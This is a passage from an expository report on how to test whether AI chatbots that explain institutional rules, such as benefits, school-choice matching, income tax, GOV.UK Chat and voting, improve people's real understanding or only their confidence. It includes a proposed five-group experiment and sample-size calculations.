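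Kölmel and colleagues suggest that earlier interactive explainers did better because they gave people extra information. That doesn't easily explain the result of the dialogue experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, where the comparison group got every explanation in a report. A long report may be harder to take in than one answer at a time, or choosing a question may make people think about what they don't know. The sliders in Karlsruhe also gave students choices, but these were about the tool's settings, and they had to spend effort learning to use the sliders.

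The explainer's accuracy also matters. The film experiments are an extreme case, but *Don't Be Fooled* found in an experiment with 160 people that wrong explanations can mislead people even when the advice is right. A study that uses only correct explanations will miss this harm.

Confidence seems to depend on something else, perhaps how easy the task feels. Readers of the simplified texts found the questions easier and were more confident. The students with sliders found their task the most demanding and rated their understanding lowest, although they scored about the same as everyone else. In the film experiments, a ready answer spared people the effort of trying to remember. None of these studies directly tested whether ease causes confidence, and people are often right to feel more confident about an easy text. But a fluent chatbot makes almost everything feel easier, including rules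 it has explained badly. This would fit the January study in which GPT-4's explanations made volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate.

If ease is the cause, a benefits office that made its chatbot more pleasant to use could get misleading results. Claimants would become more confident whether or not they could say how a rise from 1,600 to 1,950 would affect their payments.

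## What happens when people are tested on the rules of real institutions?

Most experiments described so far used classifiers, games or invented charts. Researchers have rarely tested people on the rules of an institution that makes decisions about them. The fullest such test was about an algorithm that assigns pupils to schools and junior doctors to hospitals. It didn't use AI to explain the algorithm, but it shows that people can learn a lot about how a procedure works without learning what it means for them.

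### How the school-choice algorithm works

The algorithm is called deferred acceptance, and the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described it in 1962. Each family ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order for the children, for example by distance. Every child first applies to their top choice. A school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to the next school on their list, and a full school drops a child if someone with higher priority applies. Places become final when no rejected child has a school left to apply to.

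Suppose three schools, Park, Hill and Lake, have one place each. Ana and Ben both rank Park first, then Hill, then Lake. Cleo ranks Hill first, then Park, then Lake. Park gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. Hill gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben.

1. Ana and Ben apply to Park, which keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Cleo applies to Hill, which keeps her for now.
2. Ana applies to Hill. She has priority over Cleo, so Hill keeps Ana and drops Cleo.
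3. Cleo applies to Park, where Ben has priority, and then to Lake, which takes her.

Ana lost nothing by trying for Park first, because under deferred acceptance Hill had accepted Cleo only provisionally. Ana's parents would have been right to worry about losing Hill if schools gave their places away for good in each round. Cleo would have taken Hill at once and Ana would have ended up at Lake, so she would have done better to put Hill first.

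The same reasoning holds for any family. The other families' rankings and the schools' priorities determine which schools a family could get, in Ana's case Hill and Lake. The family's own ranking can't change that set, and the algorithm assigns the school in it that the family ranked highest. So a family can't do better than to list the schools in the order it really prefers them. Economists call a procedure with this property strategyproof.

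### People who could run the algorithm but not use it

In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand this. The 542 participants were 287 Cornell University students, who came to a lab, and 255 Americans, who took part by live video. Each participant competed with three computer players for four prizes worth different amounts of money. Participants ranked the prizes, and the algorithm allocated them.

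The researchers randomly gave people one of five descriptions of the algorithm and matching training. One group learned the steps and practised them on screen. Another learned only that the computer uses everyone else's rankings to work out a set of "obtainable prizes" for each person, then gives that person the one they ranked highest. A third group learned this and the detailed steps for working out the set. A fourth got a plain-English version of the textbook definition of strategyproofness, and the last learned almost nothing. None of the descriptions advised people to rank honestly.

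Everyone then played ten rounds for money and answered 18 questions about strategyproofness. Thirteen were abstract, many of them what-if questions. For example, if you ranked the prizes B, A, C, D and got C, could you have got A by ranking it first? (You couldn't, because if A had been obtainable you would have got A or B instead of C.) The other five were practical, such as whether you sometimes have to rank your most valuable prize second or lower to earn the most.

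| What people learned | All 18 questions correct | Five practical questions correct | Rounds ranked honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 19% | 48% |
| The steps | 56% | 25% | 56% |
| The steps and the obtainable prizes | 58% | 32% | 50% |
| The textbook definition | 62% | 27% | 53% |
| The obtainable prizes only | 71% | 46% | 59% |
| Score from guessing | 47% | 50% | 4% |

By the end of training, 76% of the group taught the steps could calculate the outcome of a new case at the first attempt, without help or mistakes, which is an impressive result on a forward prediction test. But compared with people who had learned almost nothing, they had no better understanding that honest ranking was safe.

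On the practical questions, every group did worse than chance. More than half of the people who had learned the steps got all five wrong. People who lacked the idea would have got about half right by guessing, so these participants probably had a definite but mistaken mental model. They seem to have believed they should adjust their ranking to their chances, as Ana's parents would have to if places were final in each round. In rounds where participants had top priority for their most valuable prize, and so were certain to get it by ranking it first, they did not do so 34% of the time.

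People who read the description built around obtainable prizes scored much higher, though part of their advantage may come from practice, since they had trained on questions similar to the abstract ones in the test. But the textbook group had trained on nearly the same questions and scored nine points lower, so the wording itself seems to matter. Adding the detailed steps to the obtainable-prizes description removed most of the benefit. Cornell students who read the obtainable-prizes description averaged 80%, while people recruited online averaged 62%.

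People who scored above about 75% on the 18 questions ranked honestly in 83% of rounds. Those who scored lower did so in 46%, however close to 75% they came. This explains why a clear improvement in average scores barely changed average behaviour. Even with the best description, only 43% of people passed the threshold, compared with 5% of those who had learned almost nothing.

Gonczarowski and colleagues had not planned the threshold analysis in advance, although the pattern held in both samples and after they allowed for differences in attention and reasoning ability. People also took the test after playing, and some may have given answers that justified their rankings. So the result doesn't prove that raising someone's score from 70% to 85% would change what they do.

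A parent choosing a school can't use most of what the first group learned. To predict her child's place, she would need every other family's ranking, which she never sees. The property is the part she can act on. So a chatbot could correctly explain each step of deferred acceptance, and the parent could understand every step but might still put her second choice first. Similarly, explaining how the invented benefits office calculates a percentage change may not lead the mother of two to ask her employer to spread her overtime over two months.

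### Predicting a tax bill

Income tax suits a forward prediction test because the schedule is public and anyone can work out the right answer. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, gave people an incentive to forecast US federal income tax accurately, then inferred from the forecasts which mental model people had.

The researchers looked for two shortcuts. Suppose people pay no tax on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on the next 30,000, and 40% on anything above that. A woman who earns 50,000 pays 10,000, an average of 20%, but she pays 40% on each extra unit she earns. If she applies her average rate to every income, she is "ironing" the schedule, treating it as a straight line. If she assumes that every change in income is taxed at 40%, she is "spotlighting".

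| Income | Actual tax | Forecast by ironing | Forecast by spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 50,000 (her own) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 |

Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's preferred estimate is that 43% of people iron, and they found no evidence that people spotlight. The 43% depends on their statistical model, since nobody can observe a shortcut directly. If the woman in the example ironed, she would expect to keep 8,000 of a 10,000 pay rise but would actually keep 6,000.

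She would also get her own bill exactly right. A tax office that tested people only on their current income would conclude that she understood the tax, and an AI explainer that told her what she owed this year would not correct her mistake. A tester can find the mistake only by asking about incomes well above and below her own. Her wrong answers also show which shortcut she took, and so what an explanation needs to correct.

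### GOV.UK Chat

On 14 May 2026, the British government officially launched GOV.UK Chat, an AI chatbot that explains government rules. The chatbot is part of the GOV.UK app and uses about 80,000 pages of official guidance to answer questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had used it in the weeks before the launch, most often to ask about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The agency says the chatbot helps users "find and understand" trusted information.

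Before that, the service ran two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. The Government Digital Service reports the results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They can be compared with the results of an earlier pilot in 2023, which it describes in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

| | 2023 pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
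| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | 73% |
| Were satisfied | Just under 65% | 64% |
| Survey responses | 157 | 45 |

The ratings hardly changed, even though the chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The scoring is strict, since assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content.

Users may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one even though the survey didn't detect a rise in satisfaction. With 45 responses, the margin of error on the satisfaction figure is about 14 percentage points either way, so satisfaction could have risen noticeably without being detected. The newer AI models were also slower, taking an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and satisfaction went up when the researchers simulated faster answers. Users may have liked the better answers but disliked waiting for them. If so, the satisfaction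 rating combines the quality of the help with the speed of the software, and it doesn't measure the user's understanding.

The Government Digital Service used many research methods, including diaries, interviews, surveys and expert reviews of more than 1,000 answers, but it doesn't list a comprehension test. The closest was a set of 99 remote usability tests, in which each participant had five timed tasks. These might have shown whether people could use an answer correctly, but the published findings don't include a success rate. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out six criteria for judging the system, such as factual accuracy, completeness and whether an answer sticks to the official guidance. All six are about the chatbot and its answers, so a chatbot could meet them all even if its readers misunderstood it.

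The pilots also lacked a baseline. When readers of the 2024 post asked how the chatbot compared with searching the website, the project's lead data scientist replied that the team had not compared the two directly because its existing measures of search were unsuitable.

Two of the findings suggest that testing readers would be worthwhile. In 2023, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. When an answer is counted as inaccurate now, it is often because it covers only part of the question, and a claimant may have no way of noticing what is missing.

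GOV.UK Chat doesn't try to explain individual decisions. It has no access to people's records and doesn't give advice. It could tell the mother that a 20% change in income freezes a file, but not whether that is why her own payment stopped. The ratings and accuracy scores are reasonable measures for someone who only wants to know which form to fill in, because she may not need to understand anything more.

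### Wrong answers about voting

Tests of chatbots' answers about elections have the same limitation. On the eve of the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) described one such test in an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned researchers to ask seven AI services common voter questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

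Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled voters, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website.

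An earlier study, covered in September by Nix (2026) in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, found that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. This figure may be higher partly because the study counted incomplete answers. A tester has to decide how much an answer may leave out, which for a voter depends on whether she needed the missing information.

These are useful tests of the explainer, but they don't measure how many voters ended up with a false belief. A voter who reads the wrong deadline may check it on her county's website. Another may read a correct answer about postal votes and wrongly conclude that her envelope only needs to be posted by election day. To measure that, researchers would have to question the voters, for instance by asking whether someone who moved house last week can still register.

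Large studies of voters are feasible. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with registered US voters around the 2024 election, with 5,432 people in the first wave and 4,385 in the second. Participants either read an AI-generated article about election misinformation or discussed the subject with a chatbot, and the researchers measured how strongly they believed false claims about elections. This doesn't measure whether people know how to vote, but the researchers could have asked the same number of people about registration deadlines just as easily.

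### Why an institution is harder to test than a classifier

A researcher can find out what a classifier would do with an altered case by running the classifier on it, but this is often impossible with an institution. The benefits office decided the mother's March claim using her actual income, and it won't decide the claim again to show what would have happened if she had earned 1,900. Researchers can't submit claims for invented households unless the office agrees, because those claims would be false. School matching is easier to test this way because the city holds all the rankings and can rerun the algorithm with one of them changed.

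Officials also use their discretion. Suppose a caseworker may lift a freeze early if the claimant has a "good reason" for the change in her income. Caseworkers might disagree about whether a month of overtime counts, so the question "Will the office lift the freeze?" has no single right answer. Researchers could give the same file to twenty caseworkers. If fourteen lifted the freeze, a claimant would be well informed if she put her chances at about 70%, but not if she was certain of either outcome, even if she turned out to be right.

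Rules also change over time and differ from place to place. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules vary across all 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that details such as registration deadlines and polling places change with every election. Every question in a test about voting therefore needs a date and an address. Someone who learned last year's rule will fail the test, and researchers should be able to tell her apart from someone who never knew the rule, because a short notice may be enough to help the first person but not the second.

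Small changes in a procedure can reverse the right answer. If Ana's city let families list only one school, honest ranking would no longer be safe. Ana would list Park, lose to Ben and get no place, when she could have had Hill by listing it instead. A parent who had memorised "always rank honestly" would be worse off than one who knew why the advice usually works.

Finally, a result often depends on several systems together. The mother's overtime raises her tax and freezes her benefit, and if another office gives free school meals only to families whose benefit is in payment, she may lose those too. Each office may be able to explain exactly what its own software does, but nobody may be responsible for knowing the combined effect, which she needs to predict when her employer offers her the extra hours.

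### Where the right answers can come from

The simplest way around some of these difficulties is to use an official calculator, as the Social Security study did for filing ages. Researchers can enter as many made-up households as they like and change one fact at a time, which lets them write what-if questions as well as prediction questions. But a calculator covers only the rules its designers included. If the benefits office's calculator checked income and savings but ignored the freeze, a claimant who correctly predicted a freeze would be marked wrong, and a claimant who had never heard of the freeze would be marked right.

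A fuller solution is to write the rules out as a computer program. For the invented benefit, the program needs only four lines:

1. If income is at least 1,500 plus 300 per child, refuse.
2. If savings are above 10,000, refuse.
3. If income has changed by more than 20% of the earlier figure, freeze.
4. Otherwise, pay.

Researchers can then generate thousands of cases with known answers, including rare ones that a claimant may face only once. They can also check general statements, such as "a fall in income can never stop a payment". Gonczarowski and colleagues' practical questions were of this kind, and people can answer them without arithmetic.

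But someone has to interpret the rules to write the program. For example, if the income of a family with two children rises from 2,000 to 2,500, it is now over the limit of 2,100 and has also changed by 25%. The program above refuses the claim because it checks the limit first. If the third line came first, the program would freeze the file instead. The office's published description of the benefit might not give the order of the checks. The "right" answer would then be the programmer's choice, and a fair test would leave the question out or accept both answers.

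The program also gives the result that the rules require, which may differ from what the office does. If the office's software miscounts children, the program's results are the right standard for testing whether people can detect errors, but not for testing whether they can predict the office's decisions. Researchers could compare the program's results with those decisions to find real errors for the error detection test, instead of planting them.

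Past decisions are the best guide to what an office actually does, including how it uses discretion. Researchers can remove the names from closed files, show people the facts and ask what the office decided. They can also ask what-if questions if the files contain pairs of households that differ in only one recorded fact, such as the reason for a jump in income. These pairs are weaker evidence than rerunning a case with one fact changed, because the households may also have differed in some unrecorded way.

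The records also leave out people who never applied, and a decision from two years ago may follow a rule that has since changed. An appeal may reveal that a refusal was wrong, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so researchers can't assume that every unchallenged decision is correct. These mistakes don't matter for a prediction test, but for an error detection test researchers would need experts to review a sample of the files, including files nobody complained about.

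## What study could tell restored comprehension from restored confidence?

Suppose the invented benefits office wants to know whether its chatbot has restored claimants' understanding of the rules or only their confidence that they understand them. None of the experiments described so far could settle this. The closest is the Social Security study by Shymanski and colleagues, which compared real explanations with placebo ones and with none. But it used only a prediction test, and all its real explanations were correct. Shymanski and colleagues suggest comparing false explanations with placebo and real ones.

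The design proposed below does this, and its remaining parts come from other experiments. A pilot study would have to correct the numbers.

### Five groups

Researchers first show everyone the same 20 example households and what the office decided about each. They then assign people at random to one of five groups, which all get the same amount of time:

| Group | What people get | Why the study needs it |
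|---|---|---|
| No help | Only the example households | Shows what people learn from examples alone |
| Official text | The office's published rules | Shows whether the AI adds anything to what the office already provides |
| AI explainer | A chatbot whose answers the researchers have checked | The thing the office wants to evaluate |
| Placebo explainer | The same chatbot, with answers equally long and friendly but empty | Shows what attention and fluent text do by themselves |
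| Explainer with seeded errors | The same chatbot, with a few planted mistakes | Shows whether people notice when it is wrong |

The shared examples make the groups' experiences more alike. In the same team's earlier chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who got real explanations scored higher on puzzles than people who got placebo ones, with no significant difference in satisfaction. But the comparison with people who got no explanations was less clear than the researchers had expected, and they suggest making the groups' experiences more similar. The examples also help people catch the seeded errors. If the chatbot claims that a fall in income never leads to a freeze, an attentive person can remember a household whose file the office froze after a 25% drop.

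A placebo chatbot is harder to build than a placebo letter because people can ask it direct questions. Someone who asks about a rise from 1,600 to 1,950 and is told that the office reviews all changes under its verification procedure may well notice the evasion. Researchers could have all three chatbot groups choose questions from the same list, but people might learn less that way than by asking their own.

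The seeded errors also raise an ethical problem, because real claimants could lose money if they believed a false rule until the end of the study. The researchers should therefore use an invented benefit and pay people for right answers. An invented benefit also ensures that nobody knows the rules beforehand, but people will probably care less about it than they would about their own rent.

### Confidence first, then the tests

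Researchers should measure confidence before the tests, because in the lending experiment people rated their own understanding lower once they saw their results. They could tell people to expect 20 questions about whether the office would pay a household, and ask how many they think they will get right. Subtracting the actual score from the predicted score gives their overconfidence.

Everyone then answers 20 prediction questions and 20 what-if questions before judging 20 letters and chatbot statements, half of which are wrong. Finally, they try to get a file released on a copy of the office's website. The letters and the website come last because they could give away the rules. People can use whatever help their group had during this session. A month later, they estimate their scores again and take a new version of the tests without help.

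The study should also ask about something the explainer doesn't cover. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) did this with an AI tool about city council meetings. Before using it, 53% of the 72 participants knew their city's rule on public comments, and afterwards 74% did. Their belief that commenters can influence the council stayed the same, as the researchers had expected, because the tool has no information about it. If that belief had risen too, people might just have become more positive about the subject. However, some people may have learned the rule because the first survey made them curious about it, so the benefits study needs a group without help.

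### What each pattern would mean

In this table, "rises" means compared with the group that got no help.

| Confidence | Test scores | Seeded errors | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with real and placebo explanations alike | Don't move in any chatbot group | People believe them | The chatbot restored only confidence |
| Rises with real explanations | Rise with real explanations but not placebo ones, and stay up a month later | People catch most of them | The chatbot restored comprehension |
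| Rises with real and placebo explanations alike | Rise only with real explanations, and stay up | People catch most of them | The chatbot restored comprehension, but people can't tell a good explanation from an empty one |
| Rises | Prediction and what-if scores rise | People believe them | People learn what the chatbot tells them, whether or not it is true |
| Rises | Prediction scores rise, but what-if and intervention scores don't | Either | People have learned which households usually get paid, but not the rule |
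| Rises | Rise with the chatbot open, but not a month later without it | Either | People can use the chatbot but have kept little of what it told them |
| Doesn't rise | Rise with real explanations | People catch most of them | People understand more than they think, and may not dare to appeal |
| Rises | Rise as much with the official text as with the chatbot | Either | The explanations work, but they don't need an AI |

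People seem quite likely to predict well but detect errors poorly, since the apartment-price experiments found something similar. They may not know enough to recognise a mistake, or they may know enough but not be looking for one. To find out which, the researchers could warn half of each group that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes. If the warned people are better than the rest at telling wrong statements from right ones, and don't just dispute more of everything, they probably had the knowledge all along.

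A drop after a month is also ambiguous, but the group with the official text shows how much forgetting is normal.

The first row of the table depends on showing that scores did not change, and the lack of a significant difference is not enough to show that. Researchers can instead set a margin and test whether the true difference falls inside it. Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of half a year of error in the filing age and concluded that people with placebo explanations and people with none performed equivalently. That margin is too wide, because real explanations reduced the error by only about a third of a year compared with none. In a large enough study, a placebo that worked as well as real explanations would also have counted as making no difference. The margin should be smaller than the smallest gain the office would care about.

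### How many people the study needs

Suppose 50% of people without help get a question right, and the office would care about an increase to 55%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.55. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Five groups would need 7,800 people.

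Asking each person more questions reduces this number, because luck and careless slips partly cancel out. But 20 answers from one person are worth less than one answer each from 20 people, since someone who knows about the freeze will get most of the freeze questions right. If ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person and m is the number of questions, the researchers need n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m people per group:

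| Questions per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 312 | 499 | 686 |
| 10 | 156 | 367 | 577 |
| 20 | 78 | 300 | 523 |
| 40 | 39 | 267 | 495 |

The middle column is probably closest to the truth. In the line-chart experiment, nearly half of the people with a perfect explanation predicted the AI well. If those who predicted well averaged 88% and the rest averaged 53%, ρ would be about 0.14. Doubling the test from 20 questions to 40 would then reduce each group by only about 33 people.

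With 20 questions, the study needs about 300 people per group. Showing that two groups differ by less than five points takes about 330. If a quarter of the participants don't come back after a month, the researchers have to start with 440 per group, or 2,200 in all. They should name one main comparison in advance, such as real against placebo explanations, because testing many pairs of groups makes a false finding more likely.

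This doesn't help the intervention test, because each person either gets the file released or doesn't. With 330 people per group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, so the researchers would need either more people or several short tasks.

The questions also vary in difficulty, and a set of twenty that happened to be unusually easy could make an explainer look better or worse than it is. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) drew on 48 questions, gave each participant three, and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions. The benefits study could similarly give each person a different selection from a large pool.

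Many studies are smaller than this calculation would require. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) based its sample size of 286 on an assumed medium-sized effect, whereas simplified texts raised scores by only 3.9 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculated that the most common design for human ratings of language software, with three raters and 100 items, would often miss differences smaller than a fifth of the scale.

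### Campbell's law and other threats

A good test may stop measuring well once somebody's money depends on the result. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a measure counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor. One of his examples of this principle, now called Campbell's law, is a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors more if pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions that would be on the test.

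A chatbot's developer could do the same without meaning to. If the office renews the contract only when claimants' scores rise, and the developer keeps adjusting the chatbot until they do, the chatbot may end up drilling people on 20% changes and saying little about appeals. The researchers should write the test after the developer has finished the chatbot, and draw new cases each time from a program that encodes the rules. Campbell notes that an outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and he wanted institutions to build in that kind of independence. He also thought using several imperfect measures would help, though he cites Ridgeway, who doubted it. Four tests are harder to game than one, but a determined developer could train for all four.

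Campbell also wanted researchers to evaluate programmes, never the people in them. That seems right for this study, because if a claimant's score could affect her payments, she would have a strong reason to cheat, and the office could blame her for not knowing the rules.

The choice of question writers can bias a test even if nobody cheats. The office will tend to ask about the rules it publishes, and the chatbot's maker about what the chatbot explains well. A Dutch case shows what each might leave out. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, software that encodes welfare law and helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible. The researchers mapped the system, mostly from its entry in the city's public register of algorithms, and asked city staff, ombudsman staff and campaigners to add what was missing.

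The city staff added the political bodies that oversee Avola. The campaigners added ways to complain and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. The ombudsman staff mostly asked questions from the citizen's side, such as whether people know which of their data the city uses. Only six people drew on the maps, but the differences suggest that a fair test needs question writers from all these groups. The city also couldn't have supplied every right answer. Asked on its own assessment form how it measured Avola's errors, it replied that they were too marginal to quantify.

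The same study shows why questions about single decisions can't test whether someone understands the whole system. A person might predict every recommendation Avola makes without knowing what happens when one is wrong. De Troya and colleagues worked through how harm could arise and found that the city might handle complaints one at a time and never notice that many had the same cause. One ombudsman employee said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

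The researchers could ask who would find out, and how, if the invented office's software began counting one child too few in every large family. The correct answer might be "nobody", and the researchers would need to trace the office's actual procedures to know.

### Who has to understand

It is unrealistic to expect every citizen to understand every institution. Most people will never claim this benefit, and those who do have other things to worry about. de Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom that city's algorithm register was supposed to inform, and that some auditors and academics want such registers to serve watchdogs instead of the general public. Different people need to understand different things:

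| Who | What they need to understand | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | What will affect their next payment | Predict it, and keep it coming through a month of overtime |
| Officials | When the software is wrong and what to do about it | Find seeded errors and reverse them |
| Legislators | What a change in the rules would do | Say whether a 15% limit would freeze more families' payments, and which ones |
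| Journalists | Whether many complaints have one cause | Find a planted flaw in a set of case files |
| Auditors | How often the software breaks the rules | Estimate an error rate that the researchers already know |

Legislators are easy to overlook. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before adopting it. It cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. But such a vote is a weak safeguard if the councillors can't say what the software would do.

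The case for sharing out understanding like this is that people already rely on experts for most things. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that a scientific community can understand something no single member fully grasps, as long as human members understand the parts and can check and contest the whole. Relying on a human expert is acceptable because others can question her and hold her to account. If everyone relies on an AI whose output no human understands, the community has a gap in its understanding, however reliable the AI is. The argument applies fairly well to a benefits office.

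Shared understanding has limits, though. An auditor who understands the freeze can't help the mother in the week she has to decide whether to accept extra hours. Experts may also lack the information they need. For example, an ombudsman who asked how Avola's legal rules had been checked might get documents that mention "legal tests" without describing them. If the officials, journalists and auditors all use the same chatbot, they may repeat its mistakes and appear to confirm one another.

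There is also a democratic objection to testing only experts. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those in power govern them legitimately, and that merely feeling they understand is not enough. This doesn't require everyone to study the benefit rules, only that an ordinary person who wanted to check could do so. On this view, the office should test a random sample of citizens as well as the experts, after giving the citizens time and the official documents.

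To find out whether the experts can between them explain the whole system, researchers could ask everyone in the benefits office to explain the same 100 unusual decisions without AI. They could then count how many decisions nobody can explain and how many only one person can. If nobody can explain 12 and one caseworker alone can explain another 30, her retirement would leave 42 that nobody can explain. Both counts draw on software engineering. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) measures an organisation's problem by the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain, and *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) counts it as a warning sign when only one member of a team can explain a piece of code.

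### Measuring it across a society

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would track people's influence over their institutions, but hardly any would test understanding. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether humans can comprehend it. This is easy to measure, but a short law can still be administered by software that nobody understands. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted measures of this erosion exist. They propose tracking which groups have enough power to settle a decision, how small such groups can be, and whether their members are humans or AI systems. By these measures, a committee of humans who approved everything their software recommended would still look powerful. *The AI Power Disparity Index* also proposes a way to measure power.

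Surveys mostly collect opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, conducted every two months in many communities, about people's use of AI and their trust in it and in institutions. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) measured AI literacy by having members of a Dutch survey panel rate themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included three questions with right answers, but they were about face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes, not about how any institution works.

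The largest planned test is the media and AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) contains a first draft of what it will cover. According to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*, students will work in simulated online environments that include AI tools. ACER, the Australian organisation running the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. The assessment will therefore measure what students can do with media and AI, but not whether they can deal with a tax or benefits office.

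The closest proposal to this design's tests is an informal post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. It suggests that people are more disempowered if they are less able to predict what a system will do, or if they approve cases that researchers planted for them to flag. One commenter replied that planted cases would miss failures caused by an institution's incentives, such as when officials spot an error but keep quiet for fear of liability.

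A national survey that already includes questions about trust could add a few prediction questions about benefits, tax and school admissions. If researchers asked 5,000 people a single right-or-wrong question in each of two years, they could detect a change of about three percentage points. The rules will change between surveys, so the researchers would have to write new cases of similar difficulty. They would also have to ask some people to answer with their usual AI and others without it.
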